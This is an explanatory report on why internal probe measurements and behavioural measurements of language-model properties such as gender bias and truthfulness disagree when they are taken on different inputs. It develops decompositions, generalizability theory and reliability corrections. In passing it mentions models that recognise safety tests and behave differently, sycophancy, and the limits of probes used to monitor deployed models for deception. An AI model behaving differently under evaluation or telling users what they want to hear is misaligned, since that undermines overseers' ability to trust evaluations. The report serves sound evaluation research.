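# Why measurements of the same model property disagree when taken on different inputs

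## How is a property of a language model measured, and when do two measures disagree?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Researchers often measure properties of a model, such as how biased it is, how truthful, or how readily it refuses a dangerous request. They can measure a property from the computations inside the model or from the text it produces, and the two results often disagree. Researchers who find a disagreement tend to conclude that what the model represents internally differs from how it behaves. But many of them took the internal measurement on one set of texts and the output measurement on another, and the difference in texts can be enough to produce a gap.

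### What there is to read inside a model

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts by looking up a vector for each token, that is, a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the result after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, here slightly simplified:

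$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $x$ is the input text and $h_0(x)$ holds the vectors from the initial lookup. The term $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module, which moves information between token positions, and $m_k$ is the output of a second module that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

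Researchers call the numbers in $h_\ell(x)$ activations. A model has activations only when it processes a text $x$, so every score computed from them describes the model together with the texts used.

An embedding is a vector that stands for a whole word or sentence. Older systems such as Word2Vec stored one fixed vector per word. In a transformer, the vector for "bank" a few layers up depends on whether the sentence is about money or rivers. So a test designed for fixed vectors needs template sentences to put its words in to run on the newer models, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes.

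### Three families of readout

A readout is a procedure that turns a model's activations, embeddings or outputs into a score. Suppose a company wants a model to shortlist job applicants, and an auditor has to find out whether the model has a gender bias. (All the auditor's numbers are invented.)

The auditor might start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. This takes 2,000 short professional biographies, stripped of names and pronouns, each with a label for the gender of its subject. The auditor runs every biography through the model and saves the activation vector of the last token at, say, layer 20. On 1,500 of these vectors the auditor trains the classifier, usually a linear one of the form

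$$\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the raw result into a prediction. On the 500 biographies held back, the probe gets 95% right. Gender is easy to extract from the activations, although the text no longer states it.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much follows from that 95%. Barez and colleagues accept it as evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have detected something that correlates with gender in these biographies, such as choice of sport. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since the probe may be too simple to find it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, attributes the weakness to the procedure. The model and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's accuracy gives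 no information about the task the model was built for.

A researcher can check a probe in two ways. The first is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe memorised its training data. The second is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's outputs change. A change is evidence that the model uses that direction, though the deletion may also have damaged neighbouring information.

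An embedding association test measures bias by how close word vectors are to each other, without a trained classifier. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which infers bias from how quickly people pair concepts. Princeton CITP's blog post about that work, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, explains that each word is a point in a 300-dimensional space, and closeness between points replaces reaction time. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.52 to a list of male words and 0.40 to a list of female words, while "nurse" has 0.38 and 0.55. The differences are +0.12 and −0.17, and the distance between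 them, 0.29, is a crude bias score. The full test uses whole lists of occupations and standardises the result.

Behavioural measures use a model's outputs. Suppose an auditor gives the model 1,000 applications from people whom human experts judged qualified, half of them women. If the model shortlists 80% of the men and 72% of the women, the gap is 8 percentage points. The auditor could instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer". *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a critique of how the field evaluates gender bias, distinguishes these two measures because only the shortlisting gap requires correct answers to score against. It classes both as measures of extrinsic bias (bias in a model's performance or predictions), and probes and association tests as measures of intrinsic bias (bias in its representations).

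Papers differ on whether output probabilities count as internal or behavioural measurements. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, groups them with hidden activations under internal probing. This report follows Orgad and Belinkov and treats them as behaviour. The choice can make a "gap between inside and outside" appear or disappear, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses.

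### Readout, inputs, labels

Each of the auditor's scores depends on more than the readout. Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the classifier, the model, the model's training data, and the labelled data on which the researcher trains and tests the probe. Orgad and Belinkov make the same point about bias benchmarks, which usually combine a dataset with a metric, although the two are easy to separate. Their example is Winobias, a collection of sentence pairs in which a pronoun refers to someone in a stereotyped occupation. Its designers meant it for comparing a system's accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, but researchers can also use the same sentences to compare probabilities or run an association test.

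So a published measure is a bundle of a readout, an input set (the texts on which the researcher takes it) and labels. The auditor's three bundles look like this:

| | Readout | Input set | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | linear classifier on layer-20 activations | biographies without names or pronouns | gender of the subject | 95% accuracy |
| Association test | cosine similarity of embeddings | occupation words and gendered words | the list each word belongs to | 0.29 |
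| Behavioural measure | shortlisting decisions | job applications | gender, and the experts' verdict | gap of 8 points |

Each row uses a different input set and different labels. If the rows give different results, the cause could be a difference in any of the three middle columns.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language model benchmarks, points out that the items in a test are in effect a sample from a much larger set of items that could have been used instead. The input distribution is the population from which that sample is drawn. Two sets of biographies may both be fair samples from the same distribution, but a set of biographies and a set of job applications come from different distributions, however many of each are collected.

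Two measures can also disagree because they rely on different labels, which is harder to spot. A researcher who studies refusal can label prompts by whether they are harmful or by whether the model refused them. These labels agree most of the time, so people use one in place of the other. But a probe trained on harm labels detects harm, and when it fails to match the model's refusals, the cause may be the difference between the two sets of labels.

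### The arithmetic of scores

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, so many probe studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, a probe might score six biographies, with a higher score meaning "more likely a woman", and give the three women 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the three men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine possible woman-man pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off at 0.5, accuracy is four out of six. If all six scores are halved, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but every score is now below 0.5, so the probe classes everybody as a man and accuracy drops to 50%.

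For comparing two measures across several models the standard tool is the Pearson correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely a set of points follows a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose the auditor tests four models, A to D. Their probe accuracies are 80, 85, 90 and 95, and their hiring gaps are 2, 6, 4 and 8 points. The top of the fraction is 40 and the bottom is $\sqrt{125 \times 20} = 50$, so $r = 0.8$. Squaring it gives $r^2 = 0.64$, so a straight-line fit on probe accuracy accounts for 64% of the variance in the hiring gaps. With only four models, this is weak evidence of a relationship. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative, one time in five.

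Correlation also ignores levels, so $r$ would still be 0.8 if every probe accuracy were 20 points lower. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn radiologists in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that two readers' values for the same scans can have a correlation close to 1 and still agree poorly.

### Three disagreements under one name

Papers use words like "gap", "mismatch" and "dissociation" for at least three different findings.

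The simplest disagreement is a difference in level. A probe on a model's activations identifies the correct answer to 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, while the model itself answers 70% correctly. We can subtract one figure from the other because both are percentages of correct answers, but we couldn't do the same with an association score of 0.29 and a hiring gap of 8 points, which have no common scale. The comparison between the probe and the model is still a little unfair, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model may have answered without seeing any.

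Two measures can also rank models differently. From least to most biased, the auditor's probe ranks the four models A, B, C, D, while the hiring gap ranks them A, C, B, D. This matters to a company choosing between B and C, which needs to know only which model is less biased, not how biased each one is. Studies that compare intrinsic with extrinsic bias often look for this kind of disagreement and report the correlation between the two measures across models.

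Then there are verdicts on single items. Two readouts can both be right on 70 questions out of 100 and miss the same 30, or miss 30 different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a way to tell these cases apart for image classifiers and human observers. They count how often both are right or both wrong, $c_{obs}$, and correct for the overlap that chance would produce given the two accuracies, $c_{exp}$:

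$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Without the correction, the count is badly misleading. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors will still be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items.

Even after the correction for chance, item-level agreement still depends on the accuracy levels of the two measures. If the probe is right on 95% of 100 questions and the model's answers are right on 70% of the same questions, chance overlap is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. The best possible overlap is 0.75, when the probe's 5 errors all fall among the model's 30, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) gives the general limit that $\kappa$ can never be high between two classifiers whose accuracies differ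 substantially. A low $\kappa$ reported alongside a large accuracy gap may therefore be a result of that gap rather than a second finding.

An advantage of item-level comparison is that it requires both parties to respond to exactly the same stimuli. Geirhos and colleagues state this as a prerequisite, and nobody can compute $\kappa$ without it. But anyone can compare levels by subtracting 70 from 95, or rankings by correlating two columns of scores, without checking whether the scores come from the same texts. A difference between inputs can therefore be published as a finding about a model.

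### Two explanations for a gap

One explanation is that the divergence is real, and the model represents something that its behaviour does not reflect. This can happen in a transformer because later layers need not use what earlier ones computed. *LUMOS* uses the term "expression gap" for internal information that never shows up in the output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, calls the mismatch it finds a "dissociation" and warns that tests of outputs alone may miss the underlying mechanism. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) argues that probes and output probabilities are complementary measures and that neither can replace the other.

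The other explanation is that the researcher took the two measurements on different inputs. Biographies may contain many hints about gender that job applications lack. A model could then encode gender strongly on the biographies and weakly on the applications, and act on it to the same degree in both. The researcher would find a 95% probe score on the biographies and a small hiring gap on the applications. Ordinary assumptions are enough to produce this kind of disagreement, and its possible size can be calculated.

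In psychological testing, two tests of the same phenomenon should correlate, a requirement Bean and colleagues list as convergent validity. When they don't, a flaw in the tests is an obvious possible explanation. Language model researchers have often been quicker to attribute the disagreement to the model.

The explanations make different predictions. If the auditor takes both readouts on the same texts (matched inputs), a gap that came from the inputs should close, and a real divergence should leave a gap. Both explanations can be true at once, each accounting for part of a gap. Even on matched inputs, a low probe score can be ambiguous. If the probe from the biographies scores only 60% on the applications, the applications may leave little trace of gender in the activations, or the trace may be there in another form that this probe was not trained to detect. The second case is a transfer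 failure, and the auditor would have to train a new probe on applications to distinguish it from the first.

What an auditor can conclude from equal shortlisting rates depends on why the measures disagree. If they disagree only because they were taken on different inputs, a probe on real applications might give early warning of unequal treatment with little effort. If they would disagree even on the same inputs, a model could shortlist men and women at equal rates while still encoding every applicant's gender, and could begin to act on it under a different prompt. Barez and colleagues accept using probes to audit for sensitive information that a model encodes, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety.

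Orgad and Belinkov caution that better intrinsic scores can make debiasing look successful when the link between those scores and the model's decisions is doubtful. If an engineer debiases a model and the probe score falls but the hiring gap does not change, the right response depends on the cause. If the debiasing worked on biographies but did not carry over to applications, the remedy is to repeat it on applications. If the decisions do not depend on the direction that the engineer removed, repeating the debiasing on other inputs will not help.

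The two explanations have their most sharply opposed implications for monitoring. Some developers hope to run probes on a model in use, so that an alarm goes off when the activations indicate deception or harmful intent, even if the output looks innocent. This is useful only if the divergence between probe and output is real, because otherwise a filter on the output would be enough. But if a probe disagrees with behaviour mainly because the text is unlike its training data, its alarms mean little on the unfamiliar inputs where an operator most needs them. Output tests have a similar problem because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may recognise that an input looks like a safety test and behave differently.

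## How can different inputs alone make two measures disagree?

A percentage score is an average over test items, so it depends on which items are in the test. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model tells true statements from false ones. Some items are plain, with just a statement and a question about whether it is true. Others are pressured, meaning that the prompt includes a user who insists on the wrong answer. A probe on the model's activations is right on 95% of plain items and 70% of pressured ones. The model's own answers are right on 93% and 68%. (All the worked examples here use invented numbers.)

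The probe scores 95 on plain items and 70 on the others, while the model's answers score 93 and 68, so the two measures differ by 2 points on either kind of item. But the researcher tested the probe on a set that is 90% plain, and took the answers from a stress test that is only 20% plain. The probe's score is therefore 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5, and the behavioural score is 0.2 × 93 + 0.8 × 68 = 73.0. A reader could easily take the reported gap of 19.5 points as evidence that the model encodes far more information than appears in its answers.

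### Splitting a gap in two

Let $S(r,P)$ be the score of readout $r$ on input distribution $P$:

$$S(r,P) = \sum_k P(k)\, r(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of items of type $k$, and $r(k)$ is the readout's accuracy on that type. Let $a$ be the probe and $b$ the model's answers, with $P$ the probe's mix of items and $Q$ the behavioural mix. Adding and subtracting $S(a,Q)$, the score that the probe would get on the behavioural mix, gives

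$$S(a,P) - S(b,Q) = [S(a,P) - S(a,Q)] + [S(a,Q) - S(b,Q)]$$

The first bracket is the input part of the gap, since it compares the same readout on two mixes, and the second is the readout part, since it compares two readouts on the same mix. In the example, $S(a,Q)$ is 75.0, so the input part is 17.5 points and the readout part is 2.0 points.

With two types of item, the input part is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in accuracy, here 0.7 × 25. It disappears if the two sets have the same mix or if the readout is equally accurate on both types. The mix can also reverse a comparison. If the researcher had tested the probe on the set that is 20% plain and the model on the set that is 90% plain, the probe would have scored 75.0 and the model's answers 90.5. The model's answers would appear 15.5 points more accurate, although the probe is more accurate on both types of item.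 Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The split works for accuracy because accuracy is an average over single items. AUROC is an average over pairs of items, some of which combine two types, so the mix can lower it even when the probe orders the items within each type perfectly. Suppose pressure lowers the probe's scores so much that every true statement under pressure scores below every plain false one. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are under pressure, a quarter of all true-false pairs consist of a pressured true statement and a plain false one, and the probe orders all of these wrongly. Its AUROC is 1 on each type separately and 0.75 on the two together.

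### Why the split is not unique

Suppose nothing changes except that the model gives in to pressure more often and answers only 50% of pressured items correctly. The behavioural score then falls to 58.6, and the gap grows to 33.9 points.

How much of the gap comes from the readouts depends on which mix of inputs is used to compare them. On the behavioural mix, the probe would score 75.0 and the answers score 58.6, so the readout part is 16.4 points. On the probe's mix, the scores would be 92.5 and 88.7, so the readout part is 3.8 points. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who wants to emphasise the dissociation can match on the behavioural mix, and a sceptic can match on the probe's.

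The two results differ because the readouts are 2 points apart on plain items and 20 points apart on pressured ones, so the average distance between them depends on how many items are pressured. This is an interaction between readout and input, and its size is

$$\sum_k \bigl(P(k)-Q(k)\bigr)\bigl(a(k)-b(k)\bigr) = 0.7 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 20 = -12.6$$

which is exactly the difference between 3.8 and 16.4. In the original example the readouts were 2 points apart on both types, so the interaction was zero and the choice of mix didn't matter.

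Demographers have the same problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if its people are less likely to die at every age. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two such rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each group. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes two versions of the method. One uses the average of the two populations as the standard, and the other reports the interaction as a third component. In the example, the first version compares the readouts on a mix that is 55% plain, which gives a readout part of 10.1 points and an input part of 23.8.

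Economists use a closely related method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after two 1973 papers that used regressions to split wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives the same results as Kitagawa's method when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Right and wrong answers sorted by item type fit that description. Oaxaca and Sierminska also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates, not individual records. So if a paper reports the score for each item type and each type's share of the items, readers can calculate the split themselves.

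The average, 10.1 points, is the difference on a mix of items that nobody tested. *Decomposition of Differences* (Iams and Thornton, 1975) used data from the 1960 US census to show that ignoring the interaction can change the results of a decomposition. In a study of language models, the interaction may be the most interesting part. If a probe and a model agree to within 2 points on plain items but differ by 20 under pressure, that is evidence of a real divergence under pressure. Those two differences are more informative than any weighted average of them.

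### Differences that nobody recorded

The 20-point difference could still come from the inputs, because "pressured" is a broad category. Suppose that some pressured items are mild (a user mentions the wrong answer once) and others are strong (a user repeats it angrily), and that both readouts are right on 80% of the mild items and 50% of the strong ones. If two-thirds of the pressured items in the probe's set are mild, the probe scores 70% on them. If all the pressured items in the behavioural set are strong, the model scores 50%. The researcher would find the same 20-point difference, labelled as a readout effect, although both readouts are equally accurate on each kind of pressured item.

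Economists face this problem when they study wage gaps. The part of a gap that recorded characteristics don't explain may reflect discrimination, but it may also reflect characteristics that nobody recorded.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a classifier to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had jobs. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment, and about 2 points to a different mix of people. But they had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland are more educated on average. A new classifier that included education was right 70% of the time in Maryland. Most of the apparent change in the relationship therefore came from a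 difference in how educated the two populations were.

Their method also generalises the two-way split, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this line of work explicitly to Oaxaca-Blinder. Instead of choosing one of the two mixes as the standard, Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution that gives most weight to items that are common in both:

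$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

$p$ and $q$ are the two input distributions. They then split the gap into three terms: moving from $p$ to the shared distribution, changing the relationship on the shared distribution, and moving from there to $q$. They developed this split for one predictor whose accuracy drops from one place to another, but the algebra also works for two readouts. In the example, the shared distribution is about 65% plain, and the part due to the readouts is 8.3 points. What seemed to be one question therefore has four defensible answers (3.8, 8.3, 10.1 and 16.4).

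### Reweighting and its limits

A researcher who cannot run both readouts on the same texts may try to correct the comparison afterwards by reweighting. To estimate how the probe would do on the behavioural mix, the researcher gives each plain item in the probe's set a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each pressured item a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. This gives the right average but makes the estimate much less precise, because in a set of 1,000 items the 100 pressured ones now have 80% of the weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 155.

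If the probe's set contains no pressured items, the weight is 0.8/0 and reweighting is impossible. The set has no information about how the probe behaves under pressure, and more plain items will not provide any. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid when the two distributions have no common support, meaning that no input could occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states that even a partial mismatch in support makes the standard measure of how much the relationship has changed ill-defined and impossible to estimate from data, and it proposes a replacement.

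When two sets of inputs overlap only partly, a comparison can miss a changed relationship outside the overlap. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment classifier only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Their method attributed 17.2 points of lost accuracy to kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data, and almost none to a change in the relationship between people's characteristics and employment. The second figure covers only people who resemble those in the training data. It can't show whether the relationship is different for 50-year-olds, because the training data included none.

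Lack of overlap is normal for language data. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a widely used set of 400 items, half of them synthetic multiple-choice questions and half real user requests. A classifier using only word counts told the halves apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Cai and colleagues estimate their weights with a classifier trained to predict which set an item came from, and they give the most weight to items whose set it cannot predict. With an AUROC of 0.993, there are hardly any such items.

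A researcher can increase the overlap by describing the texts more coarsely. For example, two sets with no sentence in common may both contain "plain" and "pressured" items. But coarse descriptions hide differences like the one between mild and strong pressure, so reweighting by them increases overlap while making the matched items less comparable.

The way inputs are described can also change how much of a disagreement is attributed to the mix of inputs. Cai and colleagues studied satellite-image classifiers that lost accuracy on images from later years, and described the images by each classifier's own internal features. For a classifier with ordinary training, this attributed nearly all of a 7.4-point drop to a different mix of images. For one whose training had made earlier and later images hard to tell apart, it attributed 5.3 of 7.0 points to a changed relationship between features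 and labels, even though the images and dates were the same. Running both measures on the same texts avoids this problem because it requires no description of the texts.

### How inputs reorder models

Correlations across models ignore levels, so inputs disturb them only when they affect some models more than others.

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, has a standard way to work this out. Write the score of model $m$, with readout $r$, on input set $i$, as a sum:

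$$X_{mri} = \mu + \alpha_r + \beta_i + M_m + (MI)_{mi} + (MR)_{mr} + E_{mri}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_r$ is the general difficulty of the readout, and $\beta_i$ is the general difficulty of the input set. These three terms move all models up or down together. $M_m$ is what is constant about the model, $(MI)_{mi}$ is how far the model departs from the others on this input set, $(MR)_{mr}$ is the same for the readout, and $E_{mri}$ is noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs? (2026)*, a tutorial on applying the theory to language models that grade texts, also separates components that reorder the things being scored from components that shift all of them. Only the components that reorder them affect a correlation.

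Suppose 0.2 of the variance in scores across models comes from the model, 0.5 from the model's interaction with the input set, 0.1 from its interaction with the readout, and 0.2 from noise. If these components are independent, the correlation between two scores is the sum of the variance shares they have in common. Two different readouts on different input sets have only the model component in common, so they correlate at 0.2. On the same input set, they also have the input interaction in common, so the correlation rises to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

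A single readout taken on two different input sets correlates with itself at only 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so a correlation of 0.2 between the two readouts is almost as high as anyone could expect. Yet a paper that reported the 0.2 would probably conclude that the two readouts measure different things.

The reported 0.2 fits the opposite situation equally well. If the two interactions swap sizes, so that the readout matters a lot and the input set very little, the correlation on different inputs stays the same and all the informative comparisons change:

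| Comparison across models | Input interaction 0.5, readout interaction 0.1 | Input interaction 0.1, readout interaction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readouts, different input sets | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two readouts, same input set | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| One readout, different input sets | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| One readout, same input set, run twice | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If a study takes one readout on one input set and a different readout on another, researchers can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the inputs or the readouts. To find out, they need a crossed design, which takes every readout on every input set.

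The bottom row's correlation of 0.8 between two runs can mislead. Researchers often report this kind of repeatability, but *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that it generalises only to the same prompt and the same model, because any effect peculiar to that combination repeats in every run.

More items from the same source don't help much either. They reduce the noise, but even with no noise, two readouts on different input sets would correlate at only 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the case shown in the left-hand column. Using more input sets helps more. If each readout's score were an average over ten sets of its own, the correlation would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.02), or about 0.54, and it would approach 0.67 as the number of sets increased.

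### Are such large interactions realistic?

The assumed share of 0.5 for the interaction between model and inputs is realistic, since measured shares are similar or higher.

Noël studied probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers build such a probe by averaging activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and over prompts that look like everyday use, then subtracting one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the score is how well held-out texts separate along it. The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts, so Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six everyday ones, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each.

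In Noël's study of four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as that between model and items. With one evaluation framing held fixed, changing only the everyday framing moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within the range Noël obtained by varying the wording.

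The generalizability coefficient, the proportion of variance in the observed ranking that would carry over to other acceptable conditions, was 0.018 for the usual design with one wording. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. Four models are a small sample for these estimates, and the coefficient varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three model families Noël tested, below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël also varied the texts used to build the probe but kept the scoring texts fixed, so the result covers only one way that inputs can affect a measure.

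Behavioural scores show a similar pattern. *Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)* analysed safety scores on four benchmarks, each under four scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that surrounds a model and feeds it prompts). The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 58.8% of the random variance. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, but its bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the estimate is very imprecise. The benchmarks also cover different aspects of safety, such as sycophancy, and some of the interaction must come from those differences rather than from differences between the texts, so the interaction's share of the variance is an upper bound on the effect of inputs alone.

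A design with one run per condition cannot separate noise from the highest-order interaction, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good (2026)*, a paper on benchmarks that a language model scores. This is another reason to treat all such estimates with caution. In the invented example, the 0.2 labelled "noise" would include any effect specific to one combination of model, readout and input set.

### Noise can hide agreement

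Even if two readouts use the same inputs, noise lowers the correlation between them. Suppose each observed score is a true value plus random error. The errors are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, but they do increase the variance of each. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from true differences. Dividing the covariance by the inflated standard deviations gives

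$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.21. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as only 0.3.

A sensible experiment can have a reliability of only 0.1 if the models it compares hardly differ, because similar models are much harder to rank. The auditor's hiring gap of 8 points, measured on 1,000 applications, has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the true gaps of the models in the study have a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability is about 0.9. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the same experiment has a reliability of 0.12.

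Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula undoes the attenuation, but when a reliability is low, a small error in estimating it can change the corrected value a lot. An observed correlation of 0.21 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 corrects to 0.70. If the weaker measure's reliability is actually 0.05, the corrected value is 0.99, and if it is 0.2, 0.49. A study with few models could not distinguish these cases.

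The result also depends on what counts as error. In the left-hand column of the table, a researcher who takes reliability from repeated runs (0.8 for both readouts) would correct the 0.2 to 0.25, and could still report a dissociation. A researcher who takes it from different input sets (0.3) would correct the same 0.2 to 0.67. Reliability from repeated runs treats the input set as part of what is being measured. Papers that make general claims about "the bias of the model" need reliability across input sets, which counts the choice of inputs as error.

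### Agreement that comes from the texts

Shared inputs can also make two measures agree for reasons unrelated to the property they are meant to measure. In the left-hand column, 0.5 of the 0.7 correlation on the same inputs comes from the interaction between model and input set. This interaction may reflect real differences in the property. For example, one model may be more biased on biographies than on job applications, and both readouts may detect that. But if the input set consists of multiple-choice questions and some models handle that format badly, both readouts could drop for those models, and the correlation would partly measure skill with multiple choice.

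A shared property of the inputs can also make two measures correlate item by item. In a set of statements where the true ones tend to be longer, a probe's scores and the model's probabilities of answering "true" might each correlate with length at 0.7. The two would then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even if they were otherwise unrelated. Both would also look moderately accurate, because longer statements in this set are more likely to be true.

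A text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the text but no information from the model, can show how easily a dataset's labels can be predicted from its wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated such baselines for several well-known probing studies. One of them reported probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier trained on short sequences of characters and words from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes. A probe and a model's behaviour towards the user could easily agree on such texts, because both can draw on obvious cues in the wording.

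Garg concludes only that these accuracies are not enough to determine whether the model represents its users. Noël is also cautious about the AUROC of 0.993 from word counts, because the word-count classifier learned from the labels of the scoring set and the probe did not. Noël therefore added a fairer control, which builds the probe's direction in the usual way but randomly flips which prompt in each pair counts as positive. These directions have no consistent meaning, yet they reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

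Using different inputs helps rule out the quirks of one dataset, because another dataset usually lacks them. Garg found that a text-only classifier trained on comparisons of numbers ("larger than", "smaller than") scored 0.49, which is chance, when judging translations between Spanish and English. Published probes for truth reached 0.97 on the same transfer, which word patterns can't explain. High agreement between measures is therefore better evidence of a common property when the inputs differ than when they are the same, although low agreement on different inputs is only weak evidence that the measures track different properties.

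### When a probe stops fitting

A probe has training inputs as well as test inputs, and if it transfers poorly from one to the other, it can produce a gap even when both measures are tested on the same inputs. Suppose the auditor's biography probe gets 60% right on job applications, while the model gets 88% right when asked to guess the gender of the same applicants. If a new probe trained on applications gets 90% right, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 2.

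In the decomposition, $a$ can stand for either one fixed classifier or the procedure of fitting a classifier to whatever inputs are in use, and the two choices give different readout parts.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) documents such transfer failures using more than 2,000 probes trained to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The probes were scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering of correct answers above incorrect ones. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. For longer answers, the scores were 0.32 and 0.04. Linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains on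 new inputs but its relationship to the activations changes.

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough (2026)*, a study of models that control robots, tested a probe trained on familiar scenes on both familiar and altered scenes, and also trained and tested a fresh probe on the altered scenes. For the position of the robot's gripper, the first probe's result on altered scenes was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons. The fresh probe recovered only part of the loss. That part came from misalignment between the first probe and the activations on altered scenes, and the rest looks like information that had become harder to extract.

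A probe can also lose accuracy when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* found that one training objective removed information from a model's activations so thoroughly that newly trained probes lost accuracy too. Ordinary continued training only made the activations drift, and a linear map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored the original probe's performance in all nine cases.

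A low score from a fresh probe is still ambiguous, since the new texts may simply contain less information. Garg showed this with small transformers that estimate an underlying effect from the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the representation seemed to break down. The share of variance that a probe could explain in a key intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the model's prediction error rose at least twelvefold.

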